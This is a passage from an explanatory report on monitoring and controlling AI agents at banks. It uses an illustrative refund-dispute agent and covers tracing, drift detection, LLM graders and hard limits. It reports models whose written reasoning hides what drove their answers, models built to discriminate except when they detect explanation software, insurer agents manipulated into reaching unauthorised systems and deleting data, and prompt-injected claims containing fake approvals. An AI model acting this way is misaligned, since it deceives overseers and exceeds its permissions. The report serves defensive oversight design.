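MAS and eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, proposed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in a July white paper, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes. Under SAFR, software checks an agent against a registry before it evaluates any action the agent proposes. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

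### The trace of one disputed payment

At 9:14 on the morning of the tracking fault, the agent refuses a claim from a customer who says her $40 headphones never arrived. The trace might look like this (all details are illustrative):

| Field | What the bank recorded | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Dispute 48213; agent "disputes-04"; owner, head of card disputes | Which system acted and who answers for it |
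| Model version | Vendor's language model, release of 12 October | Whether the vendor had changed the model |
| Prompt version | Refund instructions, version 12 | What the bank had told the agent to do |
| Documents retrieved | Card rules on undelivered goods, September edition | Whether the agent used the current rules |
| Data read | Customer's message; payment record; one earlier dispute; fraud score of 0.04 | What the agent knew about the customer |
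| Tool called | Delivery company's tracking service, which returned "label printed" | What the outside source reported |
| Agent's note | "Parcel delivered" | How the agent read that report |
| Decision and action | Claim refused; letter sent at 9:14 | What the customer experienced |
| Human action | None before the letter; team reopened the case at 14:20 and refunded $40 | Who intervened, and when |

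The analyst can see the fault only by comparing the tool's answer with the agent's note. If the bank had saved the agent's summary of each step but not the tool's raw answers, the trace would have shown "delivered" throughout, and the analyst would have found ten refusals that all looked correct.

The record includes the prompt version because changing the instructions can alter decisions as much as changing the model can. The FSB suggests that firms using generative AI number their prompts and remain able to restore an earlier configuration.

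How much to record depends on what the firm wants to find out. Members of the Bank of England's consortium proposed working out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose each type of failure. If an agent misread tracking data, for example, an investigator would need the raw response, the agent's interpretation of it and the decision. IMDA advises firms to prioritise high-risk steps such as financial transactions. It also recommends monitoring the exchange with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that an investigator can tell where a fault began.

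SAFR would add a record made before the agent acts. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Because the record is made beforehand, nobody can later adjust the stated intention to fit the outcome, but the reasons given are still the agent's own account.

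### A common format for traces

A bank that buys agents from three suppliers may get traces in three formats, with different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software teams use for performance data, is developing a shared vocabulary for generative AI.

In OpenTelemetry, a trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start and end times, a set of labelled values and a link to the operation that triggered it. For the headphones dispute, the outermost span would cover the agent's whole run. It would contain a span for each call to the language model, each document search and each use of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out a name for model-call spans that combines the type of operation with the model requested. An investigator could follow the spans in order and see that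 the tracking lookup came just before the refusal.

The vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions up to May, which include a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier and, three versions later, a separate span for retrieving documents. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" on 21 August, with no official release. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a developer's article, reports the same status in October. It also explains that if a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name may leave out part of the data without showing an error. A manager at the bank could then see refusals fall by a third and think the agent had improved. Fngi recommends translating all names into one set before storing the data, and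 checking regularly that the dashboard still covers everything.

Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic began a public test of a feature that sends traces from its Claude models and agents to customers' existing monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the code that records what other AI software does. Engineers review the plan and the result, which seems wise.

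A bank is probably better off using the conventions now than inventing a private format. The conventions describe models and tools in general, so the bank will still need its own fields for details such as the dispute number and the employee who reopened the case.

### Keeping traces and finding them again

People who made a mistake may want to change the record of it. IMDA says firms should make sure nobody can delete records of an agent's failures, and SAFR specifies a tamper-evident, append-only log.

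A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each record a fingerprint, a short string computed from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone changes "label printed" to "delivered" in the 9:14 trace, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so the bank should give each day's last fingerprint to someone outside the team, such as internal audit. The chain also can't reveal a trace that was never added to it. The bank can catch missing traces by comparing totals. If the dispute system has 10,000 decisions, there should be 10,000 traces.

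The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months, which would often be too short here. A British customer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. American banks must keep evidence for two years that they followed the rules on electronic payments. If a bank refuses a customer's debit-card dispute, those rules also let the customer ask for copies of the documents it relied on. In the headphones case, the bank would have to send the customer the tracking record if she asked, and that record shows the bank was wrong.

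A complaint usually comes with a name and a rough date, and an examiner may ask about a whole group of cases. If the tracking service's answer has its own field, one search finds all 75 customers refused because of "label printed". Somebody would have to read all 125 refusals of undelivered-goods claims from that morning to find them if the answer were recorded only in free text.

The volume of records makes this worse. If each dispute takes 15 steps, the agent produces 150,000 recorded steps a day, or about 55 million a year. Storing them is fairly cheap, but no team can read them all, and IMDA lists extracting useful information from such logs as one of the main difficulties of monitoring agents. Software teams often deal with volume by keeping only a sample of traces. Keeping one in a hundred is enough to find a slow database, but if a customer complained, there would be a 99% chance that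 the bank had no trace of her case. The bank should keep the main steps of every dispute and save space on details such as timings and repeated connection attempts.

The traces also contain personal data. They record what people bought and, often, details about illness or divorce that customers volunteer when explaining a dispute. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises keeping prompts out of traces by default. That suits a team tracking costs, but at the bank it would remove the customer's message, which is needed to judge the decision. Fngi describes an emerging consensus for putting this content in separate event records. Engineers could then see the order and timing of steps, while only disputes and audit staff could open the message.

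A bank can make personal data unreadable in a log that nobody can alter by encrypting each customer's content with a separate key and destroying the key when the retention period ends. The log's fingerprints still match because they cover the encrypted text, which does not change. It is less settled whether destroying a key counts as erasure under data protection law.

### What happened and why

The headphones trace shows that the tracking service returned "label printed" and that the agent then wrote "parcel delivered", but it doesn't show why. The language model may have guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar phrase, or version 12 of the instructions may have led it to treat any tracking entry as proof of delivery. The customer's earlier dispute may also have influenced the decision.

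The bank can test these explanations by changing one thing in the case and running it again. It needs to run each version several times because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs of the original case. When the tracking answer is in the old format, the agent refuses in 1 of 20 runs. When the earlier dispute is removed instead, it still refuses in 19 of 20. This is good evidence that the new format caused the refusal and the customer's history did not. The bank can run this test without understanding the model's internals.

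A rerun works only if the bank can reassemble the same model, prompt and documents, which is another reason to record their versions. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that MAS's 2025 draft guidelines similarly expected firms to document development well enough for an independent party to understand a system and potentially replicate its results. But a vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time a complaint arrives, and reruns test only the causes that somebody thinks of.

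The FSB's definition of local explainability slightly blurs the distinction between recording what a system did and explaining why. The FSB defines the term as an account of how a system reached a single output. For a credit model, that means the main factors behind one borrower's score, which is an attempt to explain the score. For an agent, it means the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions, which is mostly a record.

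### Splitting a credit score

When a model turns facts about an applicant into a score, a lender can explain the score by showing how much each fact moved it. Many lenders do this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among a group of players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular machine learning tool based on this method.

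Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 600 and Ana a score of 540. Unlike the typical applicant, Ana has missed some payments and has a high card balance. The model would give 570 to an applicant with her payment record and a typical balance, and 590 to one with her balance and a typical payment record.

| Order in which the facts are added | Missed payments | High balance | Total |
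|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| High balance first | −50 | −10 | −60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −40 | −20 | −60 |

In this model, the two facts lower her score by 30 and 10 points separately but by 60 together, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The method divides the extra 20 points equally, so the facts' shares are 40 and 20 points. The shares always add up to the full difference, which is a large part of the method's appeal to a lender that has to rank its reasons.

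The shares depend on whom the lender compares Ana with. Her high balance could become the larger factor if the lender compares her with the average approved applicant, whose balance may be much lower. Neither comparison is wrong, but the lender would give Ana a different main reason under each.

The method has a deeper problem when facts about an applicant are related. Suppose a model uses only income, in a town where postcode predicts income perfectly, and an applicant's low income lowers her score by 40 points. One version of the method swaps in values for each fact independently and attributes −40 to income and zero to postcode. To do this, it scores people who can't exist, such as a low earner in a high-income postcode. Another version accounts for the link between the facts and attributes −20 to each, although the model doesn't use postcode. A lender's conclusion about whether its model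 discriminates by neighbourhood could therefore depend on which version it uses.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every added fact and exceeds a billion at thirty facts. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees. For many other models, the software estimates the shares from a sample, so two runs can give slightly different results.

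A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that explanation software generates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or sex when given data on real people, but did not discriminate when they detected these artificial inputs. The explanations then often pointed to harmless factors.

The FSB warns that explanations can be sensitive to assumptions and to correlated data, and suggests combining two or more methods. Combining methods helps less when they share an assumption, as SHAP and many alternatives do when they vary one input independently of the others.

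### Duties to give reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that having a model too complex to explain does not excuse a lender from giving the reasons.

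The commentary does not prescribe one way to find the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. American law therefore leaves the choice of comparison to the lender, and that choice changes Ana's Shapley values.

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the outcome. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her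 data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

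Shapley values are a poor substitute for the kind of answer the court suggested. Suppose Ana scores 540 points and needs 585 for a loan. With a typical payment record, she would score 590 and get the loan. But if she reads "missed payments: −40" as the number of points a typical record would gain her, she will expect to reach only 580 and still be refused. A European lender would do better to rerun the model with the changed record and tell her the result.

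The dispute agent doesn't lend money, so the adverse-action rules don't cover its refusals. The European right might cover them if a refusal affects the customer significantly enough. The small sums involved may not rule this out, since the phone bill in the Austrian case was also small.

### Trusting a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the FSB suggests that firms log that reasoning to help explain outputs. This text reads like the explanation that customers and courts want.

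*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. The researchers added hints to exam questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The two reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than half of these cases. They usually gave a plausible argument for the answer instead.

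A 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was more encouraging. It repeated the experiment with hints that took substantial reasoning to use, and found that the models nearly always wrote that reasoning down. Models apparently need to write out the steps of a hard calculation but not those of an easy one. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

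If that pattern holds, it is a problem for the bank, because a $40 dispute is easy to decide. The agent could settle on a refusal as soon as it reads the tracking record, or the customer's surname, and then write three sensible paragraphs about delivery rules. The bank should still keep those paragraphs, because they may suggest a cause it can test with reruns, but it should base the refusal letter on the raw records. A letter that quoted the tracking service's words, "label printed", would have shown the customer at once that nobody had evidence of a delivery.

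## Detecting when a system starts to go wrong

A bank that can't rely on its agent's written reasoning has to judge the agent largely by its results. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where several participants wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, and less on a model's inner workings. Firms have an interest in this change because validation delays their launches, but they are probably right that nobody can validate a language model in the old way. The change also leaves a firm with fewer other ways to catch problems if its monitoring is poor.

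Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* says boards should ask managers how they know an AI system is working as intended and how they will know when it is not. To detect problems, people usually choose a measure, set a threshold, compare the two at regular intervals, and send an alert when the measure crosses the threshold. Someone then investigates the cause and acts on it.

A loop like this produced the alert about the invented bank's tracking fault. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.) The software measured the number of refusals per 100 claims for undelivered goods, which is normally about 20. It was set to alert the analyst if this rate exceeded 30 in each of two consecutive hours. The rate was 50 at both 10:00 and 11:00, so the software sent the alert.

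The FSB suggests thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. It prefers firms to set them before seeing any results. A manager who sees 35 refusals before deciding how many are too many can easily find a reason to accept 35. The FSB also suggests closer monitoring of systems with high materiality (those that could do the most harm if they went wrong) and systems that have recently changed. People who did not build the system should do the monitoring.

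In Britain, law firms interpret financial firms' existing duties as including monitoring. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA believes firms should monitor their models continually and understand how their data changes. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) warns that a firm could breach the FCA's Principles for Businesses if it does not monitor its AI's outputs. Firms seem to fall short in practice. According to a media alert published by Wraight, *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA's October paper on good and poor practice found weak oversight, unclear accountability and "monitoring gaps".

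### A baseline from before launch

Monitoring needs a baseline, most of which comes from tests before launch. In one FSB case, a large international bank built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the simpler model already in use. In tests, the new model did not consistently do so, and its results were not reliably stable over time. The training data also did not represent the data the model would receive in live trading. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

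This was testing before launch, so it is not evidence that live monitoring works. But the mismatch between training data and live data is one of the main faults that monitoring is later used to find, and the bank found it before the model could lose any money. The bank was able to do this because it had an older model to compare with. A bank that replaces a team of clerks with an agent has no such comparison unless it measured how often the clerks were wrong.

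The FSB suggests repeating the pre-launch tests after launch. The invented bank could keep 200 old disputes with agreed answers and run them through the agent every night, with payments switched off. The cases never change, so if the agent suddenly gets many more of them wrong, the system itself has probably changed, for example because the vendor updated the model. The test would not reveal a new type of fraud, because no new cases are added.

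### Drift in the inputs and decline in accuracy

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how that data relates to the right answer. The FSB's glossary uses "data drift" roughly for the first and "model drift" for the second, though its definition of data drift also covers some relationships that no longer hold.

Inputs can drift without making a system less accurate. In December, for example, the dispute agent receives many more claims about late presents but may decide them as well as ever. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, for example if the card network shortens the deadline for disputing a payment from 120 days to 90 and the agent wrongly refunds claims that are now too late. Fraud models face both problems, because criminals change their behaviour once a model starts to catch them. In one of the FSB's examples, a firm's monitoring plan for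 a fraud model includes checks for such changes.

Lenders have long measured drift in inputs with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current spread of cases with the spread in a reference period. An analyst sorts the cases into bins and adds up the following over all of them, where ln is the natural logarithm:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

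Suppose the bank sorts disputes by amount into four bins, chosen so that each held 25% of disputes at launch. This month the bins hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Disputed amount | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
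| Largest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.23 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The top and bottom bins each changed by 15 percentage points, but the bin that shrank adds nearly twice as much to the total because 15 points is a larger share of its new size.

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.23 would prompt a closer look. These cut-offs are conventions that aren't based on the harm a shift might do and don't adjust for the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the reference period is large, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18, which looks like drift. With four bins and the dispute agent's 10,000 cases a day, it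 is 0.0003, so even a PSI of 0.02 would almost certainly reflect a real change, though the change may not matter.

The index also does not show whether claims have become smaller or larger, so the analyst still has to look at the bins. It cannot be calculated when a value appears that was absent from the reference period, because the formula then divides by zero. If "label printed" had never appeared in the tracking records before, the bank could have caught the tracking fault at the first affected claim after 9:00 with a much simpler check that sends an alert whenever the agent receives an unfamiliar value.

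### Waiting for the right answer

Accuracy matters more than drift, but a firm often can't measure it until long after the model has made its decisions. A lender might count a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within a year. It then can't finish checking January's decisions until the following January, by which time the model has approved another year of loans. The lender also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

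Disputes settle sooner, but at different speeds. A merchant may object to a refund within weeks, whereas a wrongly refused customer may complain months later or not at all. If the bank judges accuracy by the complaints it has received so far, the latest month will nearly always look best, because most of its complaints haven't arrived yet. A fairer comparison counts, for every month, only the complaints made within a fixed period after each decision, such as 30 days.

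When outcomes are scarce, the FSB suggests benchmarking, which means comparing a system's output with that of another system, ideally one that uses different data or methods. At the bank, staff could decide 50 randomly chosen disputes a day without seeing the agent's answers. A disagreement does not show who is right, but if disagreements jump from two a day to ten, the bank knows the same evening that something has changed.

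### False alarms and slow harms

The number of refusals varies from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a bank handles 100 claims for undelivered goods an hour, and each has a 20% chance of refusal, independently of the others. An alert for more than 30 refusals in an hour would then go off by chance about once every 165 hours, or roughly once a week. An analyst can handle that, but a bank that watches 100 such measures would get 14 or 15 false alarms a day, and its analysts would soon start closing alerts without reading them.

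The bank therefore waits for two consecutive hours above the threshold, which cuts false alarms to about one every eleven days across all 100 measures. On the morning of the tracking fault, the agent wrongly refused another 30 customers because of the extra hour of waiting. The bank could have avoided most of this delay with a second threshold for serious problems, as the FSB suggests. For any one measure, more than 40 refusals in a single hour would happen by chance less than once in 80 years. The bank could safely send an alert after one such hour, and would very probably have sent one at 10:00.

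Small faults are harder to catch. If the agent wrongly refuses four extra customers an hour, the two-hour rule takes about ten days on average to trigger an alert, and by then the agent has wrongly refused about 950 people. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954. Each hour, the bank adds the number of refusals minus 22 to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. In normal hours the total falls by two on average, so it stays near zero. With the fault it rises by two an hour on average, so an alert set at 20 comes after about ten hours. The bank has to accept a false alarm from this method about once a month.

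A threshold on an average can miss a harm that falls on a small group. Suppose the agent starts to misread claims written in Portuguese, which make up 1% of the total, and the share of them that it wrongly refuses rises from 1% to 21%. The overall rate of wrongful refusals rises only from 1% to 1.2%. Measuring the rate separately for each language would reveal the fault, but only if someone had thought to do so. An average can hide harm to vulnerable customers in the same way. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers together as one of the three focus areas of the FCA's October paper.

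Gradual change can also go unnoticed if the bank compares each month only with the one before. The PSI may never exceed 0.02, even as the mix of claims changes greatly over a few years. Comparing each month with a fixed period as well, such as the first month after launch, solves this.

Some harms make the bank's figures look better, as when the dispute agent asks for needless documents until customers give up. The FSB suggests that firms periodically check that their measures still suit the use. Here, that could include phoning 20 customers a month whose cases were closed as abandoned and asking why they stopped replying.

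### What a sample can prove

A firm can learn little from refusal counts and drift measures about whether a letter to a customer is accurate, so somebody has to read it. In another of the FSB's examples, a firm uses a language model to summarise documents such as prospectuses. Employees check the summaries against the originals for errors and invented content, and specialists test the model on technical topics. They also run the same query several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the answers stay similar. The firm keeps using the model, but a person must review all output before it circulates internally.

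Nobody can read 10,000 refund decisions a day, so the invented bank reviews a random sample of 300 and finds no mistakes. If the agent gets 1% of cases wrong, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, which could still mean 100 wrong decisions a day. The bank in the earlier example, which was losing $4,000 a day to wrong refunds, could also have had a clean sample.

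When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The bank needs 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to ten wrong decisions a day. Lowering it to one a day takes 30,000, which is every decision the agent makes in three days.

The bank can combine samples from different days, so ten days of 300 clean cases also count as 3,000, provided the agent stays the same throughout. The bank should therefore start counting again whenever it changes the instructions or the vendor changes the model. If the 300 cases are split equally among ten types of dispute, each type has only 30, and even if all 30 are clean, the error rate for that type could still be nearly 10%.

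This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, the limit after 300 clean cases rises from 100 wrong decisions a day to about 124. People who see hundreds of correct decisions in a row may well notice a smaller share.

A bank can make better use of its reviewers' time by checking some kinds of cases more often than others. It might review every refund above $1,000 and only a few of the smaller ones, because a mistake on a large refund costs more. It then has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is, or its estimate of the overall error rate will be wrong.

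### Watching an agent's actions

An agent can reach the right decision in a way that the firm would not have allowed. The FSB therefore suggests that firms may need to check an agent's specific actions and their consequences as well as its output. The FSB's final report includes the case of a large life insurer, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes. During testing, the insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who read only the agents' finished work could have missed both problems.

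Since each dispute's trace lists the agent's tool calls, software can check the actions in all 10,000 disputes. Some checks are fixed rules. A refund must come after a payment lookup and go to the card that made the payment, and every record the agent opens must belong to the customer in the dispute. Other checks compare the agent's actions with its usual pattern. If it normally queries the payments database three times per dispute, 40 queries in one dispute should trigger an alert even if the refund was correct. Its first query about staff salaries should also trigger one.

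Unusual actions are often harmless. The dispute with 40 queries might come from a customer who is contesting 40 payments. The bank can reduce these false alarms by counting queries per disputed payment.

For a firm trying out its first agents, the FSB suggests a check that needs no statistics. The firm gives the agent a regular checklist, and staff investigate whenever it skips a step or can't complete one. In the same example, staff also try to make the agent take prohibited actions, such as opening financial accounts.

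These checks are much better at catching strange behaviour than bad judgement. When the agent refused the claim for the $40 headphones, it made the usual calls in the usual order but misread the answer. A bank that monitored only the agent's actions would have missed all 75 mistaken refusals.

### Using one AI model to grade another

A second AI model, the grader, can read every case. The bank gives it the records of a dispute, the agent's decision and letter, and a list of criteria, such as whether each fact in the letter appears in the records. The grader returns a pass or a fail with a reason. The FSB calls arrangements in which AI helps people to oversee AI "AI-in-the-loop", and thinks that firms may need them as they put AI to more uses.

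Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are wrong. The grader flags 80% of the wrong decisions, but also 5% of the right ones. It therefore flags 80 wrong decisions and 495 right ones, so only about one in seven of its alerts is a real mistake. An analyst may find the false alarms annoying, but reviewing the 575 flagged decisions would uncover 80 mistakes, while reviewing 575 random decisions would uncover about six.

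The grader is much worse as a measuring instrument. Its raw results suggest an error rate of 5.75%, when the true rate is 1%. The bank can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong:

true error rate = (share failed − share of right decisions failed) / (share of wrong decisions failed − share of right decisions failed)

With these figures, the agent's error rate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. But if the grader fails 4% of right decisions and the bank believes it fails 5%, 575 alerts mean that the agent is making about 230 mistakes a day, while the bank thinks it is making 100. People have to check several thousand of the grader's verdicts to tell 4% from 5% reliably, so using the grader doesn't save the bank much human review if it wants an accurate error rate.

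Language models used as graders often agree with people, but their judgments can be biased. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) asked language models to pick the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good.

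Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. A bank that grades one decision at a time avoids the problem with order. A model's bias toward its own text is more worrying, because a bank may well use the same model for the agent and the grader.

### Faults that both models share

The calculations above assume that the grader is equally likely to miss any mistake, but the tracking fault shows how this can be wrong. If the agent and the grader run on the same language model, and the agent reads "label printed" as "delivered", the grader will probably do the same and pass the refusal. Suppose half of the agent's 100 daily mistakes have causes like this, and the grader misses all 50 of them and a fifth of the rest. It would then miss 60 mistakes a day instead of 20. Its pass rate would also rise, so the agent would appear to be improving on the manager's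 chart.

Buying the grader from another vendor helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

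The two models can also share a fault because they share information. If the agent wrongly notes "parcel delivered" and refuses a claim, a grader that relies on that note will find the refusal reasonable. The grader should therefore get the tracking service's raw response and decide the case before it sees the agent's decision. A customer's message can also affect both models. If a customer writes in a claim that all automated systems must approve it, the agent and the grader may both follow that instruction.

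Simple software is often a better check on an agent than another language model. A rule that lets the agent refuse a dispute on the grounds that the parcel was delivered only if the tracking record contains the word "delivered" would have stopped all 75 mistaken refusals. It could not have made the same error as the agent because it does not interpret anything. The bank can't write such a rule for every kind of dispute. For the others, the sample that people review each day should include cases the grader has passed, since any mistake that both models make will be among them.

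## Limiting what a system may do

A rule like the one that checks tracking records for the word "delivered" takes effect before any letter goes out, whereas monitoring usually finds a fault after it has harmed the first customers. A firm can also limit in advance which systems an agent can reach and how much it can spend, and require a person's approval for certain actions.

The most dependable of these controls is a hard limit, a restriction that other software enforces and that neither the AI system nor the person using it can override. American brokers have had to apply such limits to trading orders since 2011.

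### One refund, step by step

A customer disputes a $620 payment for a camera that never came. The courier's record shows that the parcel was lost, and the agent decides to refund her. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.)

When the agent opens the case, the bank's identity system issues it a credential, or digital key, for this dispute alone. The key opens this customer's payments, messages and earlier disputes, and it expires after ten minutes. Security engineers call this least-privilege access, meaning a program gets only the access its current task needs. No employee or other program shares the key, so the bank can cancel it without locking anyone else out. A thief who stole the key could read only this customer's records, for at most ten minutes.

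The agent can't write to the payments ledger. It sends a request to a refund service, which is ordinary software with a few fixed rules. The request has fields for the dispute number and the amount but not the destination, because the service always returns money to the card that paid. The service also rejects any refund larger than the original payment and any second refund for the same dispute.

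A list of forbidden actions covers the agent's other tools. The agent may not change a customer's address, decide a dispute that a bank employee has filed, or delete a log entry. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also blocks actions nobody thought to forbid. Lists of permitted actions tend to grow, however, so the bank might still keep both and use the forbidden list for actions that no manager alone may add to the permitted list.

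The $620 refund exceeds the $500 that the agent may pay without approval. The service holds the request and sends it to an analyst with the courier's record. She approves it, and the service pays. A refund above $5,000 would need two people to approve it independently. Banks have long required this dual authorisation for large transfers. A second AI model is a poor substitute for the second person because two models often make the same mistake.

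The amount is the simplest approval trigger, but the bank could add others, such as a customer's sixth dispute in a month. The bank also limits the agent to ten minutes and 40 tool calls per dispute, and a case that reaches either limit goes to staff. Without these limits, a malfunctioning agent could repeat the same steps all night, and an agent misled by a fraudster would have longer to do damage.

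Before launch, the bank ran the agent in an isolated test environment, with fictional customers and a copy of the refund service that makes no payments. The isolation depends on the test agent having no live passwords and no network route to the live systems. If the agent had either, a mistaken setting could turn a test refund into a real one.

### Caps on totals

A limit on the size of each refund doesn't stop an agent from paying too many. Suppose an agent normally pays 250 refunds an hour, averaging $40, for a total of $10,000. After a faulty update it starts to refund every claim, which costs about $16,700 an hour. A cap of $300,000 a day would stop it after 18 hours and about $120,000 in overpayments, while a cap of $13,000 an hour would stop it after 47 minutes and about $5,200 in overpayments. The hourly cap will sometimes hold up legitimate refunds on a busy afternoon, so someone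 has to be available to raise it.

Spending caps protect the bank better than they protect its customers. During the tracking fault, the agent refused too many claims and therefore spent less than usual. A cap of 40 refusals per clock hour on claims for undelivered goods would have taken effect at 9:48. Staff would have decided the remaining claims and, if they read the new tracking format correctly, the bank would have wrongly refused 24 customers that morning instead of 75.

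### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The bank shouldn't rely on an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never refund more than $500 without approval", to enforce the limit. It should probably still include one, because the agent will then make fewer requests that the refund service has to hold.

A language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and all of it affects the output. The bank's instruction makes an oversized refund less likely, but a message containing a fake note of approval from the head of disputes can make one more likely. Developers train models to give more weight to some parts of the text than to others, but this does not guarantee that a model will follow the bank's instructions. The refund service does not process the message. It compares the requested amount, 620, with the limit, 500, so nothing the customer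 writes can change the result.

If 300 disputes a day exceeded $500 and the agent followed the instruction in 99.9% of them, it would still make about two unauthorised payments a week. That figure holds only if the failures are accidental, because a fraudster who finds a wording that gets the agent to ignore the instruction can use it in a hundred claims the same evening.

The external rule is also easier to test. An engineer can try $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01 and read the few lines of code that compare the amounts. The test results still hold after the vendor updates the language model, whereas the bank would have to retest a limit written in a prompt.

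An external rule is reliable only if the agent has no other way to move money and no permission to edit the rule. An agent that can run its own code on the server that stores the $500 limit may be able to change it. Hard limits also restrict the damage from bad decisions without improving the decisions themselves. This rule checks only the amount, so it would allow a $450 refund to a customer who lied.

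SAFR, the framework that MAS and industry proposed in July 2026, applies the same idea across finance. According to Fintech News Singapore, its checks can trigger human review before an action takes effect, and it covers agents that act, for example by starting payments or submitting trading orders, but not those that only make recommendations. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes a shift away from "static model oversight". *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) lists OCBC, Visa and Mastercard among the companies in the white paper's case studies. The case studies are useful as designs, but they are the industry's own examples, not independent evidence that the checkpoints stop bad payments.

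### The older case of trading

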